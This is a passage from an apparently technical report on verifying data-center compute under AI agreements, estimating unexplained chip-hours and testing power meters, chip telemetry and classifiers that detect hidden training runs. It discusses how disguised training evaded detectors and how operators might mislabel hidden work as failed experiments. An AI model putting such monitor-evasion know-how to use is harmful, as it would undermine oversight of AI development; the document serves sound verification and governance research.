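Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance checks each spare machine, installs the software it will need, and puts it into a low-power mode. The company estimates how many machines are likely to fail at the same time and keeps enough spares to cover 99 percent of cases. At the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster, 12,500 eight-GPU servers would have about 81 failures a day. Covering 99 percent of days would take about 103 spare servers, or 0.8 percent of the total. Spares in low-power mode are easier for an inspector to verify, but the operator gets no work out of them.

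Crusoe advertises a pool of tested spares that can replace a failed machine, typically within minutes. A power event like those in the Beam run could exhaust such a pool at once. The spares presumably don't appear in customers' job logs until they enter service.

The 3.37 percent reserve in *SIGMA* may have been calculated by subtraction. In July, Microsoft's machines were available for 97.82 percent of accelerator-hours and busy for 94.45 percent, a difference of exactly 3.37 points. A reserve calculated that way would also include machines that were idle for other reasons.

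### Testing 100,000 chips over 90 days

Suppose an operator opens a data center with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers. Over 90 days, the chips supply 216 million chip-hours. The example uses the following assumptions:

- Every chip goes through 72 hours of burn-in, which allows for RDP's 48 clean hours and one day of earlier testing.
- Servers need repair at the failure rate that Kokolis and colleagues found on the larger Meta cluster, 6.5 per 1,000 servers per day. They wait three days for each repair and then take a 2.5-hour test.
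- Scheduled maintenance takes each server out for four hours a month. This figure is a guess, since published accounts describe the procedure better than its length.
- The operator keeps one machine in nine as a spare, as in the Beam run.

| Use | Chip-hours in 90 days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial burn-in | 7,200,000 | 3.3% |
| Retests after repair | 146,000 | 0.07% |
| Scheduled maintenance | 1,200,000 | 0.6% |
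| Waiting for repair | 4,200,000 | 2.0% |
| Spare machines | 24,000,000 | 11.1% |

(The rows can overlap, because spares also need burn-in and repairs.)

Retests use very little compute. There are about 7,300, and each uses only 20 chip-hours. Even if every retest also occupied a second server, retests would account for only 0.14 percent of compute. The share would reach 0.8 percent if each retest instead took 28.8 hours, the average validation time on Microsoft's new hardware in March 2025, and the chips ran throughout. The repair rate is also uncertain, because it comes from failures of large jobs on A100 chips, and not every such failure leads to a repair.

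Burn-in takes up 10 percent of the first month's 72 million chip-hours, nearly 150 times as much as that month's retests. A week of burn-in would take up 23 percent. Even a new hall of 25,000 chips would use 1.8 million chip-hours in three days of burn-in.

Seventy-two hours of burn-in could also supply enough compute to matter for an agreement. At 40 percent of an H100's peak, it would come to about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the EU's threshold for a single model. A large training run would be difficult to hide during burn-in because failures in untested machines would keep interrupting it. Thousands of independent jobs, such as research agents or text generation for later training, could tolerate those failures.

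Burn-in adds little to the residual if the operator can document nearly all of it. If the test logs are missing, it adds millions of chip-hours within a few days and then stops. An inspector shouldn't base a permanent allowance on those few days. If the allowance for testing stayed at 3.3 percent of capacity after the first quarter, the operator could attribute 2.4 million chip-hours to testing in every later month, although retests would need fewer than 50,000.

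### Announcing tests beforehand

Operators could announce burn-in and scheduled maintenance in advance, because both have set dates. The notice could list the chips' serial numbers, the test software, the start time and the expected length. Inspectors could then run the same software on a sample of machines and compare the results. Checking this work should be easier than checking an abandoned experiment, because the same test runs on thousands of machines.

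Operators can't give advance notice of repairs, but they can report each one when the ticket opens, and the retests use little compute. Spares and machines waiting for repair need continuous records because they add chip-hours every day. Bursts of testing come mainly from new halls and large updates, which operators know about weeks ahead.

An operator could abuse the notice by asking for more time than it needs. If it announced a week of burn-in for 100,000 chips but finished in three days, it would have 9.6 million chip-hours left over. A fixed limit on burn-in time would be unfair to operators that discover bad cables, as the OLMo engineers did. A better rule might require the operator to move machines into the scheduler's pool as soon as they pass, and to show the failed tests for any machine it holds back.

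## What power meters and chip telemetry can and cannot tell apart

An inspector compares an operator's records with readings from an electricity meter, which have errors too. The meter measures energy, but agreements on training usually limit the number of operations. Converting energy into operations depends on several things the meter doesn't measure.

### Why watts don't convert cleanly into operations

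The power that a chip draws has two parts:

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the overhead power the chip draws whether or not it is computing. The inspector reads P but doesn't know r, F or P₀. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports how far r can vary on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip.

| What varies | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation | Basis |
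|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 13.5 | Measured |
| The values being multiplied | 1.88 | Measured |
| Whether data comes from nearby or distant memory | 1.04 | Measured on a task dominated by arithmetic |
| Voltage, which rises with clock speed | About 1.5 | Estimated |

Operations in the experiment used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, so one kilowatt-hour could power between 1.8 × 10^17 and 4.6 × 10^18 of them. If the inspector can confirm that the chips used a 16-bit format, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, still a factor of two.

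Memory had little effect in this test because the test did so much arithmetic on each piece of data. Fetching data from a chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory beside the processor, so memory traffic should matter more when generating text with a trained model, which does much less arithmetic per fetch.

Clock speed affects r indirectly, through voltage. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock raises operations per second and power in the same proportion, so r doesn't change. But faster clocks need a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage.

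The overhead isn't constant either. An idle A100 drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after a heavy load, then settled to 76.5 watts over several readings. Energy use across three more A100s of the same model differed by only 2 to 3 percent, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't measure other chip types. An inspector would need a separate conversion for each type, and possibly for each cooling system.

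The researchers read energy from a counter on the chip and allowed for an error of ±5 percent. Nvidia documents that accuracy only for the power readings of much older chips. The A100's power reading updates about every 100 milliseconds but averages power over only 25 of those milliseconds, so it can miss most of a rapid change. An external meter avoids that problem, but it may also measure power used for cooling and lost in the power supply, depending on where it is installed.

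### Heat and power swings in the Llama 3 run

Midday heat slowed Meta's Llama 3 run by 1 to 2 percent by affecting how the chips set their voltage and clock speed, so it can also distort the conversion from energy to operations. If an inspector measured the energy per operation at night, and the chips drew the same power at midday while doing 2 percent less work, the inspector would overestimate the midday operations by 2 percent. The error would be smaller if power fell along with throughput.

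On 16,384 chips, 2 percent of a month is about 236,000 chip-hours. The actual error would be smaller because the heat lasts for only part of the day.

Meta also reported that power use across the data center could change by tens of megawatts almost instantly when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint or for communication to finish, or when the whole job started or stopped. For comparison, 16,384 H100s at their rated 700 watts draw 11.5 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers.

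A meter that adds up energy continuously captures such swings, but one that takes occasional snapshots can miss or overstate them. If power drops by 20 megawatts for ten minutes, the data center uses 3.3 megawatt-hours less. A meter that takes a snapshot every 15 minutes would record a reduction of either zero or 5 megawatt-hours.

The swings can also help the inspector check the operator's log. If the operator logged that a job on thousands of chips crashed at 14:05, power should have dropped then. A matching drop confirms when the chips stopped, but not what they had been computing.

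### How much undeclared work energy readings leave possible

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* turns these uncertainties into a limit on undeclared work. It assumes a perfect meter that nobody can tamper with, and that the declared work really ran in the declared number format. The measured energy is then

E = r_d × C_d + r_u × C_u + E₀

where C_d and C_u are the declared and undeclared operations, r_d and r_u are their average energies per operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy.

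An inspector can't object to a total that honest work could have produced. The inspector therefore has to allow for declared work at the top of its energy range and for the highest plausible overhead. If the true values were at the bottom of both ranges, the difference could have powered something else:

C_u ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_d + ΔE₀] ÷ r_min

The first term in the brackets is the declared work multiplied by the uncertainty about its energy per operation. ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about overhead, since the inspector must allow for high overhead even if the chip's actual overhead was as low as that of a cold, idle chip. Dividing by r_min, the least energy an undeclared operation could take, converts the spare energy into operations.

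The undeclared work also has to fit on the chip:

C_u ≤ (1 − h) × γ × C_max

C_max is the number of operations the chip could perform at full speed in the declared format, and h is the share of C_max that the declared work uses. γ is the speed of the undeclared work's format relative to the declared one. An A100 can run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit operations, so γ would be 2 if the declared work were 16-bit and the undeclared work were 8-bit.

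The smaller of the two limits caps undeclared work. As declared work increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls. A fully occupied chip has no room for undeclared work, whatever the energy limit is.

### One chip for one hour

Suppose an A100 runs for an hour, and the operator declares 16-bit work that uses 30 percent of its capacity. At full speed the chip could perform 1.12 × 10^18 operations in that hour, so the declared work is about 3.4 × 10^17 operations.

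The declared work would use 103 watt-hours at 1.10 picojoules per operation and 205 at 2.19, an uncertainty of 102 watt-hours. The measured range of idle power, widened for meter error, is 41.2 watts, which adds about 41 watt-hours. The inspector therefore can't rule out that 143 watt-hours went to other work. At 0.51 picojoules, the lowest measured energy for an added 8-bit operation, that would be enough for 1.0 × 10^18 operations, three times the declared amount.

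The energy limit is equivalent to 90 percent of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The capacity limit is 140 percent, because the chip has 70 percent of the hour left and 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The energy limit applies because it is lower.

The next table shows how the result changes with better information. The middle column applies the formula to the example, and the last column gives the published result for the amount of declared work that leaves the most compute unexplained.

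| What the inspector knows or assumes | 30% declared | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 90% | 116% |
| The same, and any undeclared work is also 16-bit | 60% | 66% |
| The declared format, and the energy of the declared work from rerunning it | 29% | 34% |
| All of that, and undeclared operations take at least as much energy as those in a tested language-model component | 5.8% | 7.1% |
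| All of that, and the overhead is that of a chip in use | 4.6% | 5.9% |

(The percentages are shares of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The last three rows allow undeclared work in 8-bit formats, which is also why the first row can exceed 100 percent.)

The formula may overstate the problem because it sets every uncertainty to its least favorable value at once, and a real chip may not be able to reach all those values together. But in an experiment on another A100, undeclared work equal to 41 percent of capacity stayed within the energy limit. The worst case for an inspector who has only a power meter and a confirmed number format therefore lies between 41 and 116 percent.

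The lower figures in the table depend on conditions that inspectors can't meet today. Rerunning the declared work helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed of the operator's chip during the original run. Without that speed, the worst case returns to about 100 percent, and no method of observing the clock independently is ready for use. The 34 percent figure also assumes that the energy per operation differs by only 0.05 picojoules between the inspector's hardware and the operator's. If it differed by 0.2 picojoules, the researchers' figure for chips from different vendors, the worst case would be about 54 percent.

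The 7.1 and 5.9 percent figures come from tests of two configurations of one component taken from a small language model. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful work uses that much energy.

Even 5.9 percent would be too much for reconciliation, because 1 percent of a year's chip-hours on 100,000 H100s would be enough to train a model above the EU threshold. At 40 percent of peak, that is only 0.4 percent of capacity, about a fifteenth of the 5.9 percent. The researchers give no limit for a whole facility, so scaling up from one A100 is only a rough comparison. It still suggests that an inspector should count powered chip-hours and use energy to check them, rather than use energy to count operations, because a chip that draws 370 watts all month was not idle, however many operations it performed per joule.

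### Detecting training from the facility's power

A power meter may show what kind of work is running even if it can't measure how much. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect a large training run.

The power draw of a large training run rises and falls about once a second, because in each step thousands of chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Power draw also fluctuates when a language model serves users, but without such a regular cycle, because requests start and finish at different times.

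The researchers had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the data. They adapted a published model from power grid research for training and wrote their own for inference. In the simulated training facility, one large run accounted for 90 percent of the peak load, while four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (short runs that adapt an existing model) shared the rest. In the comparison facility, inference replaced the large run and the smaller jobs remained. A simulated meter took 20 readings a second for five minutes.

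Hot or slow chips can change a run's rhythm, so the detector has to follow a frequency that drifts. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total signal strength along the path − penalties for changing frequency) ÷ number of frames

Training scores highly because its signal has one strong frequency that shifts only slowly from frame to frame. Inference can produce an equally strong signal, but its strongest frequency jumps around, and each jump lowers the score.

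Kimpson and colleagues set their detector's threshold so that 1 percent of the traces from the comparison facility would exceed it. The detector flagged every training trace when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 percent at the largest drift they tried. A simpler test for a fixed frequency flagged 98 percent with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The 1 percent false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only 200 comparison traces, two of which exceeded the threshold.

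Two readings a second were enough, provided that each averaged power over no more than half a second, so the meter doesn't have to be unusually fast. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 percent, because the averaging smoothed away a cycle that also lasted about a second.

A bigger limitation for reconciliation is that the facility may be allowed to train. The detector would then correctly flag the declared run, but the inspector would still need to know whether there was a second one. Kimpson and colleagues recognize that matching each rhythm to a run, and working out the run's size, would take other evidence.

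The detector is also largely untested on small undeclared runs. It still worked when the main run made up only 20 percent of the load, but the rest came from smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms too. The result is therefore weak evidence that the detector could find a small run in a building full of inference.

### A test the inspector can check at any time

If 1 percent of honest five-minute periods cause an alarm, a meter that checks all 288 periods in a day will raise about three false alarms daily. The inspector could wait and look at a whole day's results, but ordinary statistical tests assume the time of the test is set in advance. An inspector who keeps checking and stops at the first suspicious result will accuse honest operators more often than the stated error rate.

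Kimpson and colleagues use a test that avoids this problem. They compare each period's score with 5,000 simulated honest periods:

p = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high) ÷ 5,001

A small p means that honest work rarely scores so high. They convert p into a multiplier:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The test starts at 1 and multiplies by e after every period. It raises an alarm when the running product exceeds 1,000.

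An honest period is equally likely to produce any value of p between 0 and 1, and over that range e averages 1 (or very slightly less, since p can take only 5,001 values). The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, however long the game lasts. Likewise, an honest facility has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever causing an alarm, no matter how often the inspector looks.

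A typical honest period has a p of about 0.5, which gives a multiplier of 0.71, so the product usually shrinks. A p of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. If the score exceeds all 5,000 honest scores, the multiplier is about 35, and two such periods in a row take the product from 1 to 1,250. An obvious training run could therefore trigger an alarm after ten minutes.

In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, the test raised 3 false alarms. The researchers then simulated 200 day-long runs for each of the two disguises that had most reduced detection in single periods. For one disguise, the test flagged 68 percent of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. For the other, it flagged 44 percent within an hour and 87 percent within a day. In 25 of those 200 runs, the product didn't grow on average, so running the test longer wouldn't have helped.

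Disguise also made training less efficient. In trials with a small language model, the second kind of disguise required 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. An operator would have to hide that extra compute in its accounts too. Whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model is unknown.

The test can still raise a false alarm at an honest facility that differs from the simulated one. Suppose cooling or power-control equipment produces a steady rhythm, and every period scores at the top-10-percent mark. Each period then multiplies the product by 1.58, and the alarm comes after 16 periods, or 80 minutes. To prevent this, inspectors would have to collect honest scores from the facility itself when they could be sure it wasn't training.

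The guarantee also applies to each meter separately, so with 100 meters, the chance that at least one ever raises a false alarm could be as high as 10 percent.

### Readings from the chips themselves

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They collected these once a second from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in total. They trained a classifier to distinguish ML training from all other workloads, including inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

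The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It detected 98.9 percent of training and misclassified 3.06 percent of other work as training. It also worked almost perfectly on GPU models that were not in its examples. Detection ranged from 43 to 87 percent for the hardest disguised training, which took forms that were not in its examples.

In a data center with 10,000 chips, a classifier that makes one decision per chip every 30 seconds with a 3 percent error rate would produce about 37,000 false alarms an hour. Combining the decisions would remove many of them if the errors were random. But if the classifier consistently misclassifies one honest program as training, it will repeat the error for as long as that program runs.

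High accuracy in one study doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work on another operator's jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current to a GPU about ten million times a second, and their classifier was 97 percent accurate on model types it hadn't been trained on. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested two of their published classifiers on new recordings. One labeled all of the declared prompt processing (the stage in which a model reads a user's request) as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4 percent of it but completely missed one form of hidden training.

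Chip telemetry is also weaker evidence because the operator controls the chips. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the operator can't change the readings, replace them on the way to the inspector, or alter the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the protected hardware this requires doesn't exist yet. Until it does, chip telemetry is closer to an operator's log than to an independent meter.

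### Idle chips, stalled jobs, burn-in tests and repeated steps

Much of the compute that honest data centers leave unexplained comes from chips that are idle, waiting, under test or repeating earlier work. The table compares how four studies handled these cases: the A100 energy limit, the simulated facility meter, the telemetry classifier and the supply-current monitor.

| | Energy limit | Facility meter | Chip telemetry | Supply current |
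|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chip | Idle power measured, but not as a detection test | Not tested | Tested as one kind of non-training work | Tested: one false alarm in 8.35 hours |
| Stalled job | Not tested | Not tested | Not among the listed workloads | Not tested |
| Burn-in test | Not tested | Not tested, but a repeating non-AI program looked like training | Not among the listed workloads | Not tested, but other heavy non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time |
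| Repeated training step | Not tested | Not tested, but steps with discarded results looked like training | Not among the listed workloads | Not tested, but every window of training with discarded results caused a flag |

Total energy is poor evidence that a chip was idle. An operator who declares no work could still do 8-bit work equal to 26 percent of an A100's 16-bit capacity within the uncertainty about overhead. If undeclared operations use as much energy as those in the tested language-model component, this falls to about 5 percent. One chip in nine at a data center may be a spare, so even 5 percent per spare could total a significant amount of compute.

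The supply-current monitor did much better because it uses rapid changes in the current as well as its overall pattern. But the current readings from idle chips varied from day to day, and the monitor flagged 0.1 percent of five-second idle windows on one day and 9 percent on the next, so an inspector would need idle recordings from several days.

An inspector has to infer what a stalled job looks like from how the hardware works. When a job on thousands of chips hangs, total power should fall sharply, as it did when Meta's GPUs waited for each other. A small stall would be much harder to find. If eight GPUs each drew 600 watts less, the reading at a 20-megawatt facility would fall by only 0.02 percent. Utilization counters may not help either, because a GPU can register as busy while it runs a loop that waits for a message.

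Burn-in is difficult for a different reason. Some operators test new machines with real training jobs, so a detector that flags those tests as training is correct. Simpler burn-in programs run long series of matrix multiplications, as did some of the heavy non-AI work that kept the supply-current monitor in alarm. That alarm was correct because nobody had declared the work.

If the operator announces a burn-in test, the inspector could record it and add it to the monitor's list of permitted work. That seems reasonable for a fixed test program but risky for a test that includes training, because the monitor can fail to detect training if its reference recordings contain it.

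A repeated training step is probably impossible to identify from power alone. After a crash, the chips may repeat the same calculations on the same data, and only the training log shows that the result replaced an earlier one. In the facility simulation, three classifiers labeled training with discarded results as training in every trace. Kimpson and colleagues explain that any detector will treat two loads alike if they produce the same power readings.

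Power readings could still help an inspector check an operator's claim that it repeated steps. If the log lists a crash followed by 200 repeated steps, the meter should show a drop in power and then at least 200 more cycles. None of the four studies tried this, and it would work only if one job dominated the meter's reading.

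## An estimate of how much honest operators would leave unexplained

Suppose an honest operator runs 100,000 H100-class chips for 90 days, which supplies 216 million chip-hours. Below, we estimate how much of that time the operator could not document, using figures from other clusters and guesses where we have no figures.

### Where the chip-hours go

To count each loss only once, the estimate first sets aside chips that are under test, in repair or held as spares. It splits the remaining chip-hours evenly between large training runs and experiments. It counts restart losses only in the large runs, and losses from failed or abandoned jobs only in the experiments.

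| Source of loss (millions of chip-hours) | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.1 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 72 hours of burn-in for none, a quarter or all of the chips, plus retests after repairs |
| Repair and maintenance | 2.8 | 5.4 | 12.5 | 2.5, 6.5 or 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, from Meta's larger research cluster; three days' wait per repair; four hours' maintenance a month |
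| Spare machines | 1.8 | 7.3 | 24.0 | 0.8% under ByteDance's rule, 3.4% in Microsoft's reserve, 11.1% in Beam's racks |
| Restarts and repeated steps | 3.2 | 7.8 | 14.2 | Losses of 3% (ByteDance's best), 7.7% (Beam's last stretch) or 16.5% (all of Beam, without the days of other use) |
| Failed and abandoned experiments | 10.6 | 30.2 | 60.2 | 10%, 30% or 70% of experimental time |
| **Total** | **18.4** | **52.6** | **118.5** | |
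| **Share of the quarter** | **8.5%** | **24%** | **55%** | |

(Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The largest row is also the least certain. In the Shanghai job records, failed jobs took about 10 percent of GPU time and cancelled jobs over 60 percent. The low figure includes only the failed jobs. The high figure is based on counting every cancelled job as abandoned, which must be too high because researchers often cancel a job when the model has stopped improving. The middle figure is based on a guess that a third of the cancelled time produced nothing useful.

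The high figure for spares is pessimistic too, because Beam's spare machines ran lower-priority jobs that may well have been useful. A real cluster is also very unlikely to reach the high value in every row at once.

Meter error is missing from the table because it isn't a loss. If the inspector counts powered chip-hours, the main risk is mistaking an idle chip for a busy one. The supply-current monitor made this mistake in 0.1 percent of idle windows on one day and 9 percent on the next. Applying rates of 0.1, 4.5 and 9 percent to the spare machines gives about 2,000, 330,000 and 2.2 million chip-hours, respectively. The spares row already includes those hours, so they enter the estimate only when the operator has records showing the machines were idle and the meter appears to contradict them. Estimating operations from energy use would produce a much larger error, as Kimpson and colleagues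 found.

### How operators make the records

Scheduler logs outline each job. Kokolis and colleagues describe how the scheduler on Meta's research clusters automatically restarts a job under the same job number if a failed health check ends it. An inspector could therefore join the pieces of an interrupted run, at least when the machine was at fault. Failed health checks also help corroborate a claimed crash. Fewer than 1 percent of successful jobs coincided with a failed check, so one at the time of a claimed crash is unlikely to be chance.

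But a health or error log can point to the wrong cause. When chips exchange results, a working machine may report a timeout because another machine is still loading data. The log would correctly show that the job stopped, but an inspector relying on it could check the wrong repair ticket.

Beam's phase records show what happened within a job. For each named phase, Reflection's tracing software recorded the duration, the machine, the process and the training step. The company calculated goodput by sorting the durations into groups.

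In a typical Beam restart on 6,144 chips, the median 5.5 minutes of detection and rescheduling took about 563 chip-hours, and the 4.2 minutes of starting the trainer took about 430. If the job crashed at step 10,200 and resumed from a checkpoint at step 10,000, the 200 steps it had to repeat would go into a third group, for repeated work.

The phases have to cover the whole interruption. In one restart that Reflection measured during reinforcement learning, the job had restored its checkpoint after only 11.8 percent of the time between the failure and the first completed step. If the log had marked the job as recovered at that point, the other 88.2 percent would have been left unexplained.

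The tracing also doesn't record what arithmetic the GPUs did. It measures time on the host processors that direct the GPUs, so it shows only that the program was in a training phase.

Reflection's logbook contained the reasons that software couldn't supply. On-call engineers searched it for earlier cases of the same fault, so they had their own incentive to keep it accurate. An inspector could compare an entry with the phase timeline and the repair ticket.

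An operator could rewrite all of these records afterwards. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) proposes a way to prevent that. Devices on the cluster's outside network links compute hashes of the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest that matches each group of hashes to a piece of work. The inspector later picks hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into isolated computers inside the data center, which check it against the hashes and rerun the work.

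Phase records could go through the same system. Reflection sent its phase records to an outside monitoring service. If an operator sent such records over a monitored link, the devices would hash each entry soon after the event. The operator could still write a false entry, but it would have to do so before knowing which hours the inspector would ask about.

Cankaya's proposal is a working draft, and some of its components don't exist yet. Training is harder to cover than inference, because the outside links carry files, commands and text but not the exchanges between chips during a training step. Covering training would require the monitored area to enclose the whole training cluster, or the devices to capture much faster internal traffic.

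### What remains unexplained with each kind of record

**Finished outputs only.** The operator can show the final models from its large runs and the model or test score from each successful experiment. The entire gross loss is unexplained. (Meters that confirmed idle spares could reduce the middle figure from 24 to about 21 percent.)

**Operator's logs.** The operator also has scheduler, machine-health and repair logs, and the inspector accepts what they say. Some losses will still have no usable entry. Nobody has measured how many, so the estimate borrows three figures from elsewhere:

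- Low, 1 percent: the share of interruptions with an unknown cause in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs.
- Middle, 10 percent: the same share with watchdog timeouts included.
- High, one third: the gap between Microsoft's two figures for the unused capacity of its cluster.

These are rough substitutes, since an operator may know exactly how long an interruption lasted without knowing its cause.

**Tamper-evident logs.** Software records every phase of work in a form that the operator can't change later, and inspectors rerun a random sample. The estimate assumes that this reduces the share of losses without usable records by a factor of ten, which is a guess. Reflection's records give some support for the middle and high values of that share, 1 and 3.3 percent. One of its 99 recorded failures in reinforcement learning had an incomplete record, and its published goodput figures for pretraining differ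 by about 3.6 percent of the chip-hours lost.

| Records | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished outputs only | 8.5% | 24% | 55% |
| Operator's logs | 0.1% | 2.6% | 19% |
| Tamper-evident logs | 0.01% | 0.4% | 2.8% |

(Shares of the quarter's 216 million chip-hours. The last two rows include idle time that the meter misreads.)

Ordinary logs make the largest difference, at least in theory. With tamper-evident logs, misread idle time accounts for nearly two fifths of the middle estimate, so a better test for idle time would then help about as much as better records.

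### What an inspector could confirm

The 2.6 percent for the operator's logs assumes that the inspector believes them. Some entries deserve more belief than others.

| Entry | Middle estimate (millions of chip-hours) | What an inspector could confirm | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-in or retest | 1.9 | Which machines were involved, and the result, by repeating the test on a sample | That the chips ran only the test |
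| Repair or maintenance | 5.4 | That the machine was off or drew idle power | That the work needed so much time |
| Idle spare | 7.3 | That it drew idle power | Any jobs it ran while waiting |
| Restart or repeated steps | 7.8 | That power fell when the job stopped; the repeated steps, if the checkpoints survive | What the discarded steps computed, if they don't |
| Failed or abandoned experiment | 30.2 | That the chips were busy; the work up to the last checkpoint, if the files survive | Everything after that checkpoint, or the whole job if there is none |

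The last two rows contain 38 million chip-hours. If a tenth of those have no usable record, the logs explain the other 34 million, or 16 percent of the quarter's chip-hours, but could misdescribe them. Surviving checkpoints would let inspectors verify some of this work, though nobody knows how much. An inspector who looked only at the unexplained 2.6 percent would therefore miss a bigger opportunity to cheat, because an operator might be able to label hidden work as failed experiments instead of leaving it unexplained.

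Idle machines may allow a stronger test. Cankaya describes filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. The machine has to keep all the data to answer, which leaves no room for a model. Filling the memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes and filling their disks would take hours, which seems tolerable for spares and machines awaiting repair. But the inspector would have to tell from the response time whether the data came from that machine or a neighbor, and nobody has yet demonstrated this.

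For the other entries, inspectors have to rerun samples. If a share p of the entries is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya calculates that if 300 checks find no problem, there is 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the entries are false. With 3,000 such checks, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, so sampling is attractive at this scale.

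But p is a share of whatever the inspector samples. Small jobs far outnumber large ones on research clusters, so a random sample of jobs could easily miss a large false entry. The inspector should instead pick a random chip and a random moment, then ask what was running, so that p becomes a share of chip-hours.

The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false entry. If a check exposes one only half the time, 300 clean checks put the upper limit on false entries at 2 percent instead of 1.

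Honest operators won't produce perfectly clean samples either. If 0.4 percent of chip-hours were unexplained, an inspector would find no good evidence in about 12 of 3,000 checks, and could then be 95 percent confident only that the true share was below about 0.65 percent. Under Cankaya's rules, an operator that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright, so an honest operator would be penalized for a broken disk. A rerun that gives a different result leads to an investigation instead, because the cause may be technical. Cankaya does want tests to identify typical false alarms before the system goes into use, and both sides to agree in advance on how an investigation would proceed.

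### The percentages in FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts an H100's speed at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster's quarter comes to

216 × 10^6 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

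One percent is therefore about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and 10 percent is about 3 × 10^25, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The next table compares this capacity with several limits.

| Limit or model | FLOP | Chip-hours needed | Share of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: training needs approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 7,000 | 0.003% |
| MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 70,000 | 0.03% |
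| MIRI draft: ban on all training | 10^24 | 700,000 | 0.33% |
| EU AI Act: presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10^25 | 7.0 million | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 26.7 million | 12.4% |
| Former US reporting rule | 10^26 | 70 million | 33% |

(The limits apply above each figure. The US rule came from an executive order that is no longer in force.)

If only finished outputs are available, the middle estimate leaves about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, twice the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The operator's logs reduce this to 7.9 × 10^24, slightly below the EU figure. Tamper-evident logs reduce it to 1.2 × 10^24, which is still above the level at which the draft treaty bans training.

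For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. An honest operator with the best records would leave unexplained about 25 times as much compute as such a group could supply in a quarter.

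The limits also determine how many entries inspectors have to rerun. To be 95 percent confident that false entries on this cluster add up to less than 10^24 FLOP in the quarter, they have to rerun about 920 entries and find none of them false. A limit of 10^23 FLOP requires about 9,200 reruns, and a limit of 10^22 FLOP requires about 92,000.

The same unexplained hours could count for up to twice as many FLOP as this conversion gives. H100s can do 8-bit arithmetic up to twice as fast as 16-bit, and the draft treaty counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. However, the hours would come from different machines at different times, so they would suit small experiments better than a large training run.

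The draft treaty would also improve the records by requiring parties to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An experiment on 1,000 chips would reach that limit after about seven hours. Even if the experiment crashed and the researcher deleted everything, the inspector would already know what had been planned.

### Which inputs matter most

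The next table shows how the residual changes when we vary one input at a time and keep the others at their middle values. The starting point is the 2.6 percent residual with the operator's logs.

| Input | Range | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Losses without a usable record | 1% to one third | 0.4–8.2% |
| Experimental time that fails or leads nowhere | 10–70% | 1.6–4.4% |
| Successful experimental work whose outputs are gone | 0–5% | 2.6–4.2% |
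| Experiments' share of job time | 20–80% | 1.9–3.2% |
| Spare machines | 0.8–11.1% | 2.3–3.5% |
| Large runs' loss to restarts and repeated steps | 3–16.5% | 2.4–3.0% |
| Repair and maintenance | 1.3–5.8% | 2.5–2.8% |
| Burn-in | None or all of the chips | 2.5–2.8% |

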